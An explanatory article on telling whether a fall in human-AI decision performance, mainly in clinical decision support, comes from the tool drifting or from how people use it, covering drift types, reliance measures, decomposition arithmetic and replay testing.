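# Diagnosing whether decline in human-AI decision performance comes from the tool or its use

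## What does it mean for decision support to stop helping?

Decision support is software that advises a person but leaves the decision to them. Examples include hospital alerts, software that reads medical images, risk scores for judges and language models that suggest a diagnosis. An organisation that adopts such a tool usually compares its decisions before and after. If they improve but the improvement later shrinks, the organisation has to find out why, and this comparison does little to explain it.

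RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, and Rutgers Robert Wood Johnson Medical School studied 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals that had adopted the Epic Deterioration Index. The index is a score based on electronic health records, used to alert rapid-response teams when patients are getting worse. Mortality among the patients studied fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (2026).

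In a hypothetical second year, mortality climbs back to 21%. A laboratory may have changed how it reports a blood test, making the score too low. Nurses may have begun to dismiss the warnings after too many false alarms. Doctors may have lost the habit of looking for early signs themselves, or a hard winter may have brought in sicker patients. Any of these could have caused the rise, and the mortality rate alone isn't enough to determine which did.

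Even the first-year gain may owe less to the tool than it seems. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers hospital tools of this kind, found five groups that had reported mortality. Four saw it fall after adoption, but only Winslow and colleagues found a statistically significant drop. They ran their tool silently for ten months and then live for another ten. Deaths fell among patients at risk by the tool's thresholds, but also among patients who never triggered an alert. The review lists staff training, altered workflows and the Hawthorne effect (people work differently when they know they are being watched) as possible reasons. Gains from a launch campaign will fade when the campaign ends, even if the tool stays accurate.

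### Joint, tool-alone and unaided performance

Separating these explanations requires three measurements. Joint performance is how good a person's decisions are with the tool's advice. Tool-alone performance is how good the decisions would be if the person always followed that advice. Unaided performance is how good the person's decisions are without the tool. The mortality figure in the hospital example reflects only joint performance.

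The benefit of a tool is a difference between two of these quantities:

benefit = joint performance − unaided performance

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" to mean that a human and an AI together do better than the human alone, and "synergy" to mean that they do better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

Human-AI combinations commonly outperform unaided people (augmentation), but they do not commonly outperform the better of the human or the AI alone (synergy). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, combinations beat unaided people by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the two alone. The second estimate rests on only 171 comparisons because few experiments also measured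 the AI by itself. Most of this research therefore could not determine whether a weak joint result came from a weak tool or from poor use of a strong one. Vaccaro and colleagues add that their estimates do not establish what happens to skill over the longer term.

A study from the University of Montreal Hospital Center shows the difference on a small scale. The tool, computer-aided detection for colonoscopy, marks possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* groups 1,700 procedures by their place in the doctor's working day and gives the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma.

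| | First three procedures of the day | Later procedures |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool (joint) | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Without the tool (unaided) | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Benefit | +10.5 points | −1.0 point |

The benefit disappears by the later procedures. The unaided rate holds steady, which is evidence against general tiredness and against harder patients later in the day. Drift is also unlikely, because software seldom becomes outdated within a few hours. The remaining explanation is the doctors' response to the prompts, and the study's title names alert fatigue. The figures are not conclusive, because the assisted and unassisted procedures involved different patients and the confidence interval for the later assisted ones runs from 33.8% to 46.3%.

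Joint performance and benefit fell together in Montreal, but if unaided performance rises while joint performance stays level, the benefit shrinks and no patient is worse off. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six endoscopists after their training and found better results in independent colonoscopies among those who had trained with AI detection. Doctors who have learned what a tool can teach them will gain less from having it switched on. Lindner, Buch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and proof-of-concept of a complex intervention to support appropriate imaging*, raise the possibility that good practice persists after general practitioners stop opening a German tool that advises them on scans for muscle and joint pain. Falling use is therefore poor evidence of failure. Their trial run,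 with two doctors and four patients, did not test this possibility.

Conversely, a tool's measured benefit grows when unaided performance falls. A study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), looked at colonoscopies done without AI in four Polish centres. Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection to 22.4% in the three months after. If assisted detection had held steady over the same period, the tool's measured benefit would have risen by six percentage points, and a manager who watched only that number would have seen an improvement. It therefore matters whether the baseline is people's performance before they ever used the tool or current users' performance without it.

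Unaided performance also changes for reasons unrelated to the tool. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), a paper on systems that choose which cases to hand to a human, cites fatigue and cognitive biases. It criticises most earlier methods for assuming that the expert does not change.

### The candidate causes

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) covers how to monitor AI-enabled medical devices in use. It groups changes in patients, clinical practice and data inputs as data drift, and lists user behaviour and workflow as additional factors. One of its questions is how usage patterns influence a device's performance over time. A usable list of causes has to be more detailed than this.

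Drift is a fall in tool-alone performance over time caused by changes in the data, the setting or the software. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) presents the view of an expert group convened by the British medicines regulator. The paper classifies drift by which statistical distribution has changed, with *X* for the inputs and *y* for the outcome the tool predicts.

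- The inputs change, so that P(*X*) differs from before ("covariate drift"). In one evaluation of an AI reader for breast screening, a software update to the mammography equipment altered the images, and the rate at which women were called back tripled although nobody had touched the AI model.
- The outcome becomes more or less frequent, so that P(*y*) differs ("target drift"). The COVID-19 pandemic did this to models that had learned the pneumonia rates of earlier years.
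- The relation between inputs and outcome changes, so that P(*y*|*X*) differs ("concept drift"). After vaccination, the same infection no longer carried the same risk of death.

Software changes can also cause drift. A vendor may release a new version, or a hospital may change the score threshold for alerts, and the tool then gives different advice for the same patient. Rotalinti and colleagues classify a changed threshold as concept drift, although the hospital's IT department would consider it a change of settings.

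Definitions of drift vary. Rotalinti and colleagues use the term for any mismatch between new data and the training data, even a harmless one. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* defines it as a loss of performance caused by changes in data, which excludes losses caused by software updates. Drift can have abrupt practical effects. During the first wave of COVID-19, shifts in the data changed the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily turned its alerts off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

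The tool can also stay the same while people's reliance on it changes. Reliance is how often a person follows the tool's advice when their own judgement differs from it. People can follow it too often (over-reliance) or too seldom (under-reliance), and a shift in either direction can lower joint performance. Doctors in one emergency department followed a prescribing aid for pneumonia most closely just after its launch, which *Improving antibiotic prescribing for adults with community acquired pneumonia* (2008) attributes partly to novelty and early teaching sessions. Junior staff there rotated about every three months, and such turnover can change a department's reliance even if no individual changes their habits. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (2025) found only one study on the effect of a rotating workforce and none on how newcomers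 take up a tool already in place. It also found that papers rarely identified outcomes more than a year after introduction, so few could show a decline in the second year.

Misuse here means using the tool on cases, at times or for purposes it was not made for. Rotalinti and colleagues imagine a program that detects early signs of Alzheimer's disease from speech. Its developers trained it on native English speakers from one region, but a health service deploys it nationally, and it flags healthy people who have other accents. They class this as covariate drift, which is statistically correct, but it is also misuse, because somebody chose to use the program on people it was not made for. Older research on automation defines the term differently. In Parasuraman and Riley's taxonomy, which *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) summarises, "misuse" is over-reliance on unreliable automation and "disuse"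 is under-reliance on reliable automation.

Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance caused by working with the tool. The Polish colonoscopy result is the obvious candidate, but *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, season and a change in patients as other explanations that the study could not exclude.

The remaining factor is case mix, the make-up of the cases that arrive, including how hard they are and how common the condition is. For example, when cancer screening resumed after being suspended during the pandemic, more patients came with advanced disease. Average performance may change when the proportions of different case types change, even if the tool and its users handle each type as well as before. Changes in case mix overlap with changes in inputs and outcome frequency. The same influx of patients can make the work harder for everyone and also take a model outside the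 range of its training data.

### Why the cause matters

These causes need different remedies. Retraining the model on recent data would probably not have helped with the later colonoscopies in Montreal, since the same software had helped earlier in the day. The mammography update, in the view of Rotalinti and colleagues, called for new decision thresholds to suit the new equipment software, which a refresher course for radiologists would not have provided. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* (2025), a review of tools in primary care, describes both kinds of problem. Some alerts appeared, or failed to appear, because data in the record were missing or outdated. In another case, clinicians used the calculators inside the alerts less and less. A practice manager who sees only that fewer alerts lead to action cannot tell whether the data are faulty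 or clinicians have lost interest.

The wrong remedy can also make things worse. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this loss. If an alert has drifted and a hospital responds to its fading benefit by urging staff to follow it more often, more of the alert's errors will reach the final decisions.

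### A pathway from fault to harm

Sebin and Karaman Sebin offer a way to place the causes. They trace a risk through five stages, from a fault upstream of the tool to harm to a patient, and attach to each stage things to monitor and things to do. A selection from their scheme:

| Stage | What to monitor | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Upstream vulnerability | Missing data, shifts in measurement, disagreement over labels | Hold deployment; revise the data or the measurement |
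| 2. AI behaviour | Local performance, errors by subgroup | Restrict use; revalidate; return to an earlier version |
| 3. Human-workflow mediation | Agreement with wrong advice, overrides, alert burden | Redesign the workflow; clarify roles; adjust alerts |
| 4. Decision or system effect | Tests, referrals, waiting times, workload | Adjust the threshold; add capacity |
| 5. Downstream harm | Harm and near misses per use | Contain; report; correct; withdraw |

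A changed data feed or a new software version occurs at the first stage and appears at the second as lower tool-alone performance. Version changes are frequent. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices in radiology had received software updates. A shift in case mix also occurs at the first stage. Misuse belongs mostly to the second stage, where Sebin and Karaman Sebin place a poor match between a tool's intended use and the clinical setting. A change in users' reliance on the tool belongs to the third.

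Data from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya illustrate why the stages need to be assessed separately. Reviewers examined 1,469 patient encounters in which a language model had advised the clinician, and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Of these recommendations, 67 reached the final documentation. If the documentation reflects what the clinicians decided, the error pass-through (the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that end up in the final decision) was about 58%. Someone who read only this study might expect injuries, but a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events were attributed to the tool. The trial's results alone would not reveal the problems at the second and third stages.

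Deskilling fits the scheme less neatly because the pathway follows a case from the data to the patient, and a doctor's unaided skill is not a stage in it. That skill still affects how many errors she catches at the third stage. Sebin and Karaman Sebin mention deskilling among the long-term effects that researchers have barely quantified. The pathway has no place for a benefit that shrinks because people have improved, since nothing has gone wrong.

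The pathway is meant as a tracing device, and real events may branch, recur or skip stages. Nobody has yet validated it prospectively, and it has no numerical thresholds. One cause can also act at several stages. In an example from Rotalinti and colleagues, a sepsis alert prompts earlier treatment, which changes the patients' physiology, the tests that doctors order and the relation between early signs and later illness. These changes all feed back into the data on which the alert depends. Even when investigators can identify every source of such a decline, measuring how much each contributes remains an open challenge, according to Rotalinti and colleagues.

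## How can a measured decline be divided between the tool and its use?

Suppose that every case has a correct answer and that reviewers can establish it afterwards. Joint performance is then the share of final decisions that are right, and three numbers determine it:

joint accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·s

Here a is the tool's accuracy, or tool-alone performance. The share of final decisions that are right is r when the tool is right and s when the tool is wrong. The formula requires no assumptions about how people think, because it only counts the right decisions in each of these two groups of cases. *AI Reliance & Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same accounting for decisions with two options, where final accuracy is the sum of correct adherence (a·r) and correct overrides ((1 − a)·s).

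In this invented decline, all three numbers change:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool accuracy, a | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Right decisions when the tool is right, r | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Right decisions when the tool is wrong, s | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Joint accuracy | 91.4% | 86.3% |

In 1,000 cases from the first period, the tool makes 100 errors and its users correct 50 of them. In 1,000 cases from the second, it makes 160 errors and they correct 48. The users are correcting almost as many errors as before, so it isn't obvious how much of the 5.1-point fall they caused.

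The override rate is easy to log but would be of little help. If each decision has two options, users overrule the tool in 8.6% of cases in the first period and 7.3% in the second, a change that few managers would notice. Schoeffer and colleagues show how little one can learn from such a rate. If the tool is right in seven of ten cases and the person follows it in seven, the person gets all ten decisions right by overruling only the three errors, but only four right if all three overrules fall on correct advice. A person who follows 70% of the advice but cannot tell good advice from bad would be right 58% of the time on average.

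### Why the answer depends on the order

The tool's share of the decline depends on whether a is changed before or after r and s, and both orders are equally valid. Changing a first, with r and s at their old values, lowers accuracy from 91.4% to 88.6%, so the tool accounts for 2.8 points. If r and s are changed first, the tool accounts for 4.0 points.

| | Tool | Use | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
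| Tool's change entered first | 2.76 | 2.36 | 5.12 |
| Tool's change entered second | 4.02 | 1.10 | 5.12 |
| Average of the two | 3.39 | 1.73 | 5.12 |

A tool error lowers decision accuracy more when users are worse at catching it. When a case moves from "tool right" to "tool wrong", the chance of a right decision falls from r to s, so the tool's contribution is the change in its accuracy, a, multiplied by (r − s). Since r − s is 0.46 in the first period and 0.67 in the second, the same six-point loss of tool accuracy lowers decision accuracy by 2.8 points among the old users and 4.0 among the new ones. The 1.26-point difference exists only because both the tool and its use changed, and arithmetic alone can't determine which to attribute it to.

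Demographers faced this problem when they compared death rates in populations with different age structures. *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) describes the solution that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. She split the difference between two rates into a part due to composition and a part due to the rates within each category, weighting each part by the simple average of the two populations. With "tool right" and "tool wrong" as the categories, her method gives the 3.39 and 1.73 points in the last row of the table. Her three-component version keeps the interaction separate, giving 2.76 points for the tool, 1.10 for use and 1.26 for the two together. Both versions need only proportions, so a hospital could send those to its vendor without sharing patient files.

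Economists usually know the problem from the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a regression method from 1973 that became standard for studying wage gaps. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of it. The original Oaxaca-Blinder method uses one of the two groups as the reference, and *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out that this assigns the whole joint effect, or interaction, to one factor or the other. The choice of reference group therefore changes the result unless the interaction is zero.

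When there are more than two factors, they can be changed in more orders. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each factor's contribution over all these orders. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies it to banks' forecasts for stress tests and expected credit losses. Each order of changing the inputs explains the gap between two forecasts exactly but splits it differently, and the Shapley averages also add up to the whole gap. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) credits Shorrocks with deriving this kind of averaging from Shapley's axioms, which gives the rule a basis beyond convenience.

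If r and s count as separate factors in the example, the three factors can be changed in six orders. Averaging over these orders attributes 3.39 points of the decline to the tool and 2.60 to the fall in s, while the small rise in r offsets 0.87 points. This is more informative than a single figure of 1.73 points for use, because it shows that users followed good advice slightly more often and corrected bad advice much less often.

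Averaging the estimates from the two choices of reference group can also hide that they have opposite signs. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, asked whether differences between male and female intensive care patients on admission explained the gap in their mortality. Among patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher. The admission differences added 2.1 points to this gap with women as the reference group but reduced it by 0.7 points with men as the reference, although the second estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The sign reversed at least once in 27 of 139 subsets of the data with ordinary linear regression, and in 76 with TabPFN, a more flexible model. Most of the reversals were not statistically significant. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting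 both estimates so that readers can see such conflicts.

The accuracy formula can produce the same reversal. Suppose r had risen to 0.98 and s had fallen only to 0.35. With the old tool, this change in use would have raised joint accuracy by 0.3 points, because that tool made few errors for people to miss. With the new tool, it would have lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Two analysts could then disagree about whether people had got better or worse at using the tool. They would still agree on the direction of the tool's own contribution, which cannot change sign as long as r exceeds s in both periods.

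Sampling error is often a bigger worry than the order. The estimate of s uses only the cases where the tool was wrong, and these are few when the tool is good. With 200 reviewed cases per period, the example would contain 20 errors in the first period and 32 in the second. The fall in s would be 20 points, with a 95% margin of roughly ±27 points, which is too uncertain to assign blame. With 1,000 cases per period, the margin shrinks to about ±12 points.

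### When errors become harder to spot

The more serious flaw is that the division treats r and s as properties of the users, when they also depend on which cases the tool gets right and wrong. If the tool's new errors are harder to recognise, s falls even though users haven't changed their behaviour.

Suppose that users catch 70% of glaring errors and 20% of subtle ones, in both periods:

| Per 1,000 cases | Period 1 | Period 2 |
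|---|---|---|
| Glaring errors | 60 | 32 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 128 |
| Errors that users correct | 50 | 48 |
| s | 0.50 | 0.30 |

These figures are the same as in the original example, but here the users are as vigilant as before. The tool is now responsible for the whole fall in s, so it accounts for about 6.0 points of loss, of which the rise in r offsets 0.9. The tool's share of the 5.1-point decline could therefore be either 3.4 or 6.0 points, and we can't tell which from a, r and s alone. If a software update removed obvious mistakes and introduced less obvious ones, the standard division would wrongly attribute the resulting fall in s to users paying less attention.

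The same thing can happen to r. If the tool loses accuracy mainly on difficult cases, the cases it still gets right will be easier, and users will get more of those right with or without its help. A change in case mix can move all three numbers at once, and the formula has no term for it. An analyst can divide the cases into types and repeat the calculation for each, if every type contains enough of the tool's errors.

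Separating harder errors from poorer use requires further data. Evaluators can grade the errors by difficulty and compare s within each grade. The graders must not know what the users decided, since otherwise they might call an error subtle just because everyone missed it, which would be circular. Evaluators can also show current users the tool's old errors among other cases. If current users correct half of them, as their predecessors did, the way people use the tool probably hasn't changed. However, users may recognise old cases, and they may be more careful than usual if they know they are being tested. Randomised designs, discussed in a later section, offer stronger comparisons.

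Even with such data, the two causes may not be independent, because a change in the tool can alter how people use it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 lay participants used a model to help distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever. A version trained on too many dengue cases disrupted their ability to judge when to rely on it. If something similar happens in a hospital, the tool has caused the worse use, and dividing the decline between "tool" and "use" describes the mechanism without identifying who or what started it.

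### Four outcomes when person and tool disagree

A further source of evidence is what users thought before they saw the advice. With that on record, an analyst can see whether the advice changed a decision and whether the change was for the better. Von Felten and colleagues use a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that covers the cases in which either the first judgement or the advice is right, but not both. The names below follow Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments:

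| First judgement | Advice | Person changes to the advice | Person keeps the first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Two rates summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first row where the person changes to the correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the second row where the person keeps a correct judgement. Both would equal 1 for a perfect user. Von Felten and colleagues leave out cases where the first judgement and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool or thought the same.

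These rates help to explain a fall in s. Take a decision with two options, and assume that people never abandon an answer on which they and the tool agree. A wrong recommendation can then lead to a right decision only if the person was right at first and stood firm:

s = share of the tool's errors on which the first judgement was right × relative self-reliance

In the first period, users might have been initially right on 62.5% of the tool's errors and kept that judgement in 80% of those cases, which gives s = 0.50. It could then fall to 0.30 in two simple ways. Users might still keep their correct judgements 80% of the time but be initially right on only 37.5% of the errors, or they might be initially right as often as before but keep those judgements only 48% of the time. Retraining people to trust their own judgement would address the second problem but do little for the first.

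If users' first judgements are right less often, the tool's errors may now fall on harder cases, or the users may have lost skill. First judgements alone cannot distinguish these causes. Having users judge a set of old cases without advice would help, because only lost skill should lower their scores on that set.

When a question has more than two options, people who reject a wrong suggestion must still find the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 difficult questions, of which the model had answered 76 wrongly. With one form of assistance, 77.0% of participants adopted the model's suggestion when it was right, and 61.0% did so when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. In a task like this, s can therefore be low even among people who are properly sceptical.

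Researchers do not agree on how to score reliance. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 experiments used a traditional measure, under which every wrong decision after wrong advice counts as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake. Ten used the two relative rates. Two used a finer scheme that labels all eight combinations of first judgement, advice and final decision, including the case in which a person abandons a correct answer that matches the tool's advice. In a two-option task, the traditional over-reliance rate is 1 − s, which is also the error pass-through, so it is as ambiguous as s. Agreement rates and switching rates, each reported in eight experiments, do not show whether the reliance was appropriate.

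### How much people rely, and when

The four outcomes classify each decision in hindsight. A doctor who follows a tool that is right nine times in ten will sometimes be wrong, and the table then records incorrect AI reliance even though her choice was sensible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that such definitions lead to contradictions. Teams that do better than unaided people but worse than the AI alone appear to rely on it too little, yet most of their individual mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as relying on it too much.

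Their alternative compares people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own judgement and the AI's recommendation. She knows how often the person and the AI each tend to be right in cases of that kind, and she can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Her choices set a standard that doesn't depend on luck in single cases.

In a small example of the framework, a radiologist judges 100 scans, each with two possible answers, and then sees the tool's advice. The two agree on 60 scans and are right on 57 of them. They disagree on the other 40. The image is clear in 25 of these, and the tool is right on 20 and the radiologist on 5. The image is blurred in the remaining 15, and the tool is right on 3 and the radiologist on 12. The tool alone therefore gets 80 scans right, and the radiologist alone gets 74.

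After seeing the advice, the radiologist follows the tool on 20 of the clear disagreements and 10 of the blurred ones. If the tool is right at its usual rate in both groups, 23 of the 40 decisions are correct.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | Share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Rational baseline, R₀ | Score from always following whichever of the two is better overall | 80 |
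| Rational benchmark, R | Best expected score from choosing case by case | 89 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark, Rₘ | Best expected score from choosing case by case at the person's own reliance level | 86 |
| Behavioural performance, B | The score that the person actually achieves | 80 |
| Reliance loss | (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀) | 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33 |
| Discrimination loss | (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) | 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 |

The rational decision-maker follows the tool on every clear scan and the radiologist on every blurred one, and gets 57 + 20 + 12 = 89 decisions right. She follows the tool 25 times out of 40, so the appropriate reliance level is 62.5%. The radiologist over-relies, at 75%. To measure the resulting loss, the framework uses the score that the rational decision-maker would get if she also had to follow the tool 30 times. She would follow it on all 25 clear scans and five blurred ones, and score 86. The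 radiologist therefore loses three right decisions by following the tool too often and another six by following it on the wrong scans.

The denominator, R − R₀, is what a perfect combination of radiologist and tool could add to the better of the two alone. Here it is nine decisions, and the radiologist loses all nine. A warning that the tool does badly on blurred scans addresses the larger part of that loss, while an instruction to "trust the tool less" addresses the smaller part.

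*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that reliance can change without any gain in discrimination. In the experiment, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants also saw the two separate assessments. When these agreed, people followed the combined advice more often, although the experimenters had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed. When they disagreed, seeing the disagreement did not change people's decisions. A redesigned screen can therefore raise r and lower s without any change to the underlying model.

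Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments, and in each the framework changed or extended the original interpretation.

- Lai and Tan had asked people to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it beat their actual decisions in every condition. Even the rational decision-maker gained little from the human judgements. Telling people the AI's accuracy worked better than showing them a heatmap of important words. Reliance loss was similar in the two conditions, but people who knew the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss.
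- Bansal and colleagues had used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. They suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal in every condition, but this cost them very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.
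- Fogliato and colleagues had asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, and had found no clear difference between those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's and those who saw it straight away. In the reanalysis, the people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The LSAT result matters most for diagnosing a decline. A hospital that found its doctors were over-relying on the tool would probably try to fix that, but in Bansal's experiment, fixing over-reliance would have left most of the loss in place.

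None of the three experiments compared a before and after. To study a decline, one would calculate the quantities for each period. If the tool became less accurate, its score in the baseline calculation would fall. New errors with no visible sign would also lower the rational benchmark, since even the rational decision-maker could not avoid them. New errors with a visible sign that users ignored would increase the discrimination loss. This partly repairs the flaw in s, because it replaces "hard to spot" with the question of whether the information in the case reveals the error. The losses should be reported as numbers of decisions as well as fractions. If over-reliance lost three decisions in each period but the possible gain fell from nine decisions to four and a half, the reliance loss would double from 0.33 to 0.67.

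The benchmark is also difficult to estimate because real scans do not fall neatly into two types. If the analyst treats each scan as unique, the rational decision-maker effectively knows the answer to every disagreement. In the example, she would score 97 instead of 89, and the losses would become 0.41 and 0.59. Guo and colleagues treat this benchmark as an upper bound and obtain a lower bound by grouping similar cases. Their conclusions held under both, but the size of a loss in a hospital's own data could depend heavily on how the analyst groups the cases.

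Guo and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the framework. Discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves, and a single number does not separate these causes. A remedy for one kind of loss will probably affect the other kind too. The framework also treats a decision as a choice between two recommendations, which fits poorly when the answer is a quantity, since people often settle somewhere between their own estimate and the tool's. The decomposition of forecasting skill, covered in a later section, is better suited to probabilities.

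### The need for a judgement before the advice

Calculating anything beyond a, r and s requires knowing what the person thought before seeing the tool's output. Without that, an analyst cannot identify disagreements between the person and the tool, and so cannot measure reliance. Experiments can easily collect this information, and 20 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a decision before showing the advice. A hospital record that contains only the tool's output and the final diagnosis is enough for the accuracy formula but not for any of the later calculations.

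Asking people for a first judgement before they see the tool's advice would fill the gap from then on, but it may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Fogliato's participants relied on the AI differently when they had to commit to an answer first. A department that adds this step after noticing a decline will therefore have trouble comparing the new data with the old. People in a hurry may also enter a careless first answer because they know the advice is coming.

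A first judgement also doesn't necessarily show what people would think if they had never used the tool. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated contact with the model could influence participants' estimates even before they saw its advice on a case, so they included trial order in their analysis to track this. If a doctor has gradually come to judge cases as the tool does, her first judgement will match its advice more often, leaving fewer disagreements in which to detect her reliance.

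A second radiologist could supply the missing judgement instead, by reading a sample of scans without the tool. The framework of Guo and colleagues allows this because it treats the human who makes the recommendation and the human who decides as separate roles. The analysis would then show how the first radiologist chose between the tool's answer and her colleague's opinion, which she never saw. This is only a rough guide to how she treated her own opinion.

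## How can one tell whether the tool has got worse?

Four tests help detect drift and trace it to the software, the data or the patients. None requires knowing what users did with the advice.

| Test | What a difference points to | What remains possible if there is no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: run a fixed set of old cases through today's system | A change in the software, its settings or its data feed | Poor advice on new cases |
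| Re-scoring: run new cases through the original model and compare its accuracy with earlier years | A change in the patients, the data or the outcomes | A harmful software update |
| Re-extraction: compare the inputs that the tool received live with the same inputs drawn later from the database | A faulty or incomplete live feed | A change that affects both copies of the data |
| Independent labelling: have experts judge new cases without seeing the advice | A change in tool-alone performance | A loss confined to rare types of case |

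Replay comes first because it needs no new labels. Rotalinti and colleagues instead suggest first checking whether performance has deteriorated, then looking for changes in the population or the measurements, and finally reviewing the labels. Their order suits an organisation with up-to-date outcomes, but replay can reveal a fault before any outcomes are known.

### Replaying old cases

The organisation saves a few hundred patient cases at launch, together with the tool's answers, and later runs the same cases again. Because the cases are the same, a change in the patients cannot explain any different answers.

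Replaying saved cases using the exact numbers that the model received tests only the model and its threshold. Replaying them from the original laboratory messages, scans and notes also tests the code that turns these records into inputs. If the saved numbers give the old answers but the saved records do not, the fault is in that code.

A replay of saved cases cannot detect changes that happen before the point where those cases enter the system. The mammography update that tripled recall rates altered new images as the equipment produced them, so a replay of old images would have produced the same answers as before.

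Many hospital alerts are fixed rules rather than statistical models, and software changes can break them suddenly. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that malfunctions were widespread and often lasted a long time. Common causes included changes in codes and fields, software upgrades, accidental editing or disabling of rules, and faults in connected systems. For example, if the pharmacy gives a drug a new code, a rule that uses the old code will stop working. The study's survey of chief medical informatics officers found that most of their health systems had experienced at least one malfunction in the previous 12 months, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety.

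Wright and colleagues found that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect. A replay set should therefore include cases that ought to trigger the alert as well as cases that ought not to. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving the way a patient takes a drug, including both false and missing alerts. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the whole body. If all the replay cases involved tablets, the hospital would miss such a fault.

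A hospital can often predict when an alert tool might fail. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar malfunctions across organisations and record systems, including some that occurred after updates to code sets, during system upgrades and when staff moved rules between computing environments. A hospital can rerun its old cases after each of these events instead of waiting for complaints. Erroneous alerts contribute to alert fatigue, so by the time anyone investigates, the tool's fault may look like careless use.

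Language-model advisers need a modified replay, because the same model can give different advice on the same case. A hospital that uses a model over the internet may also get a new version without installing anything. The hospital should therefore run its old cases twice at the start to measure how often the advice differs by chance.

Suppose a hospital runs the same 500 cases through the tool twice in a row, and the advice differs in 25 of them. If a replay six months later differs from the original run in 60 cases, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The vendor may have replaced the model, or somebody may have changed the standing instructions sent with each question or the documents the model draws on. The hospital can tell which of these changed only if it has logged all three.

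Reviewers should check the 60 cases where the advice changed, because different advice isn't necessarily worse. If 35 went from right to wrong, 15 from wrong to right and 10 from one wrong answer to another, the tool now gets 20 fewer of the 500 replayed cases right, a fall in accuracy of four percentage points. If the old cases are public, the new model may have been trained on them, and a good score would then be weak evidence of how well it will do on new patients.

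### Scoring new cases with the original model

Re-scoring means running the original model on cases from different years. If the model does worse on this year's patients than on those of earlier years, a software update cannot be the reason. Running the current version on this year's patients as well shows the effect of the update.

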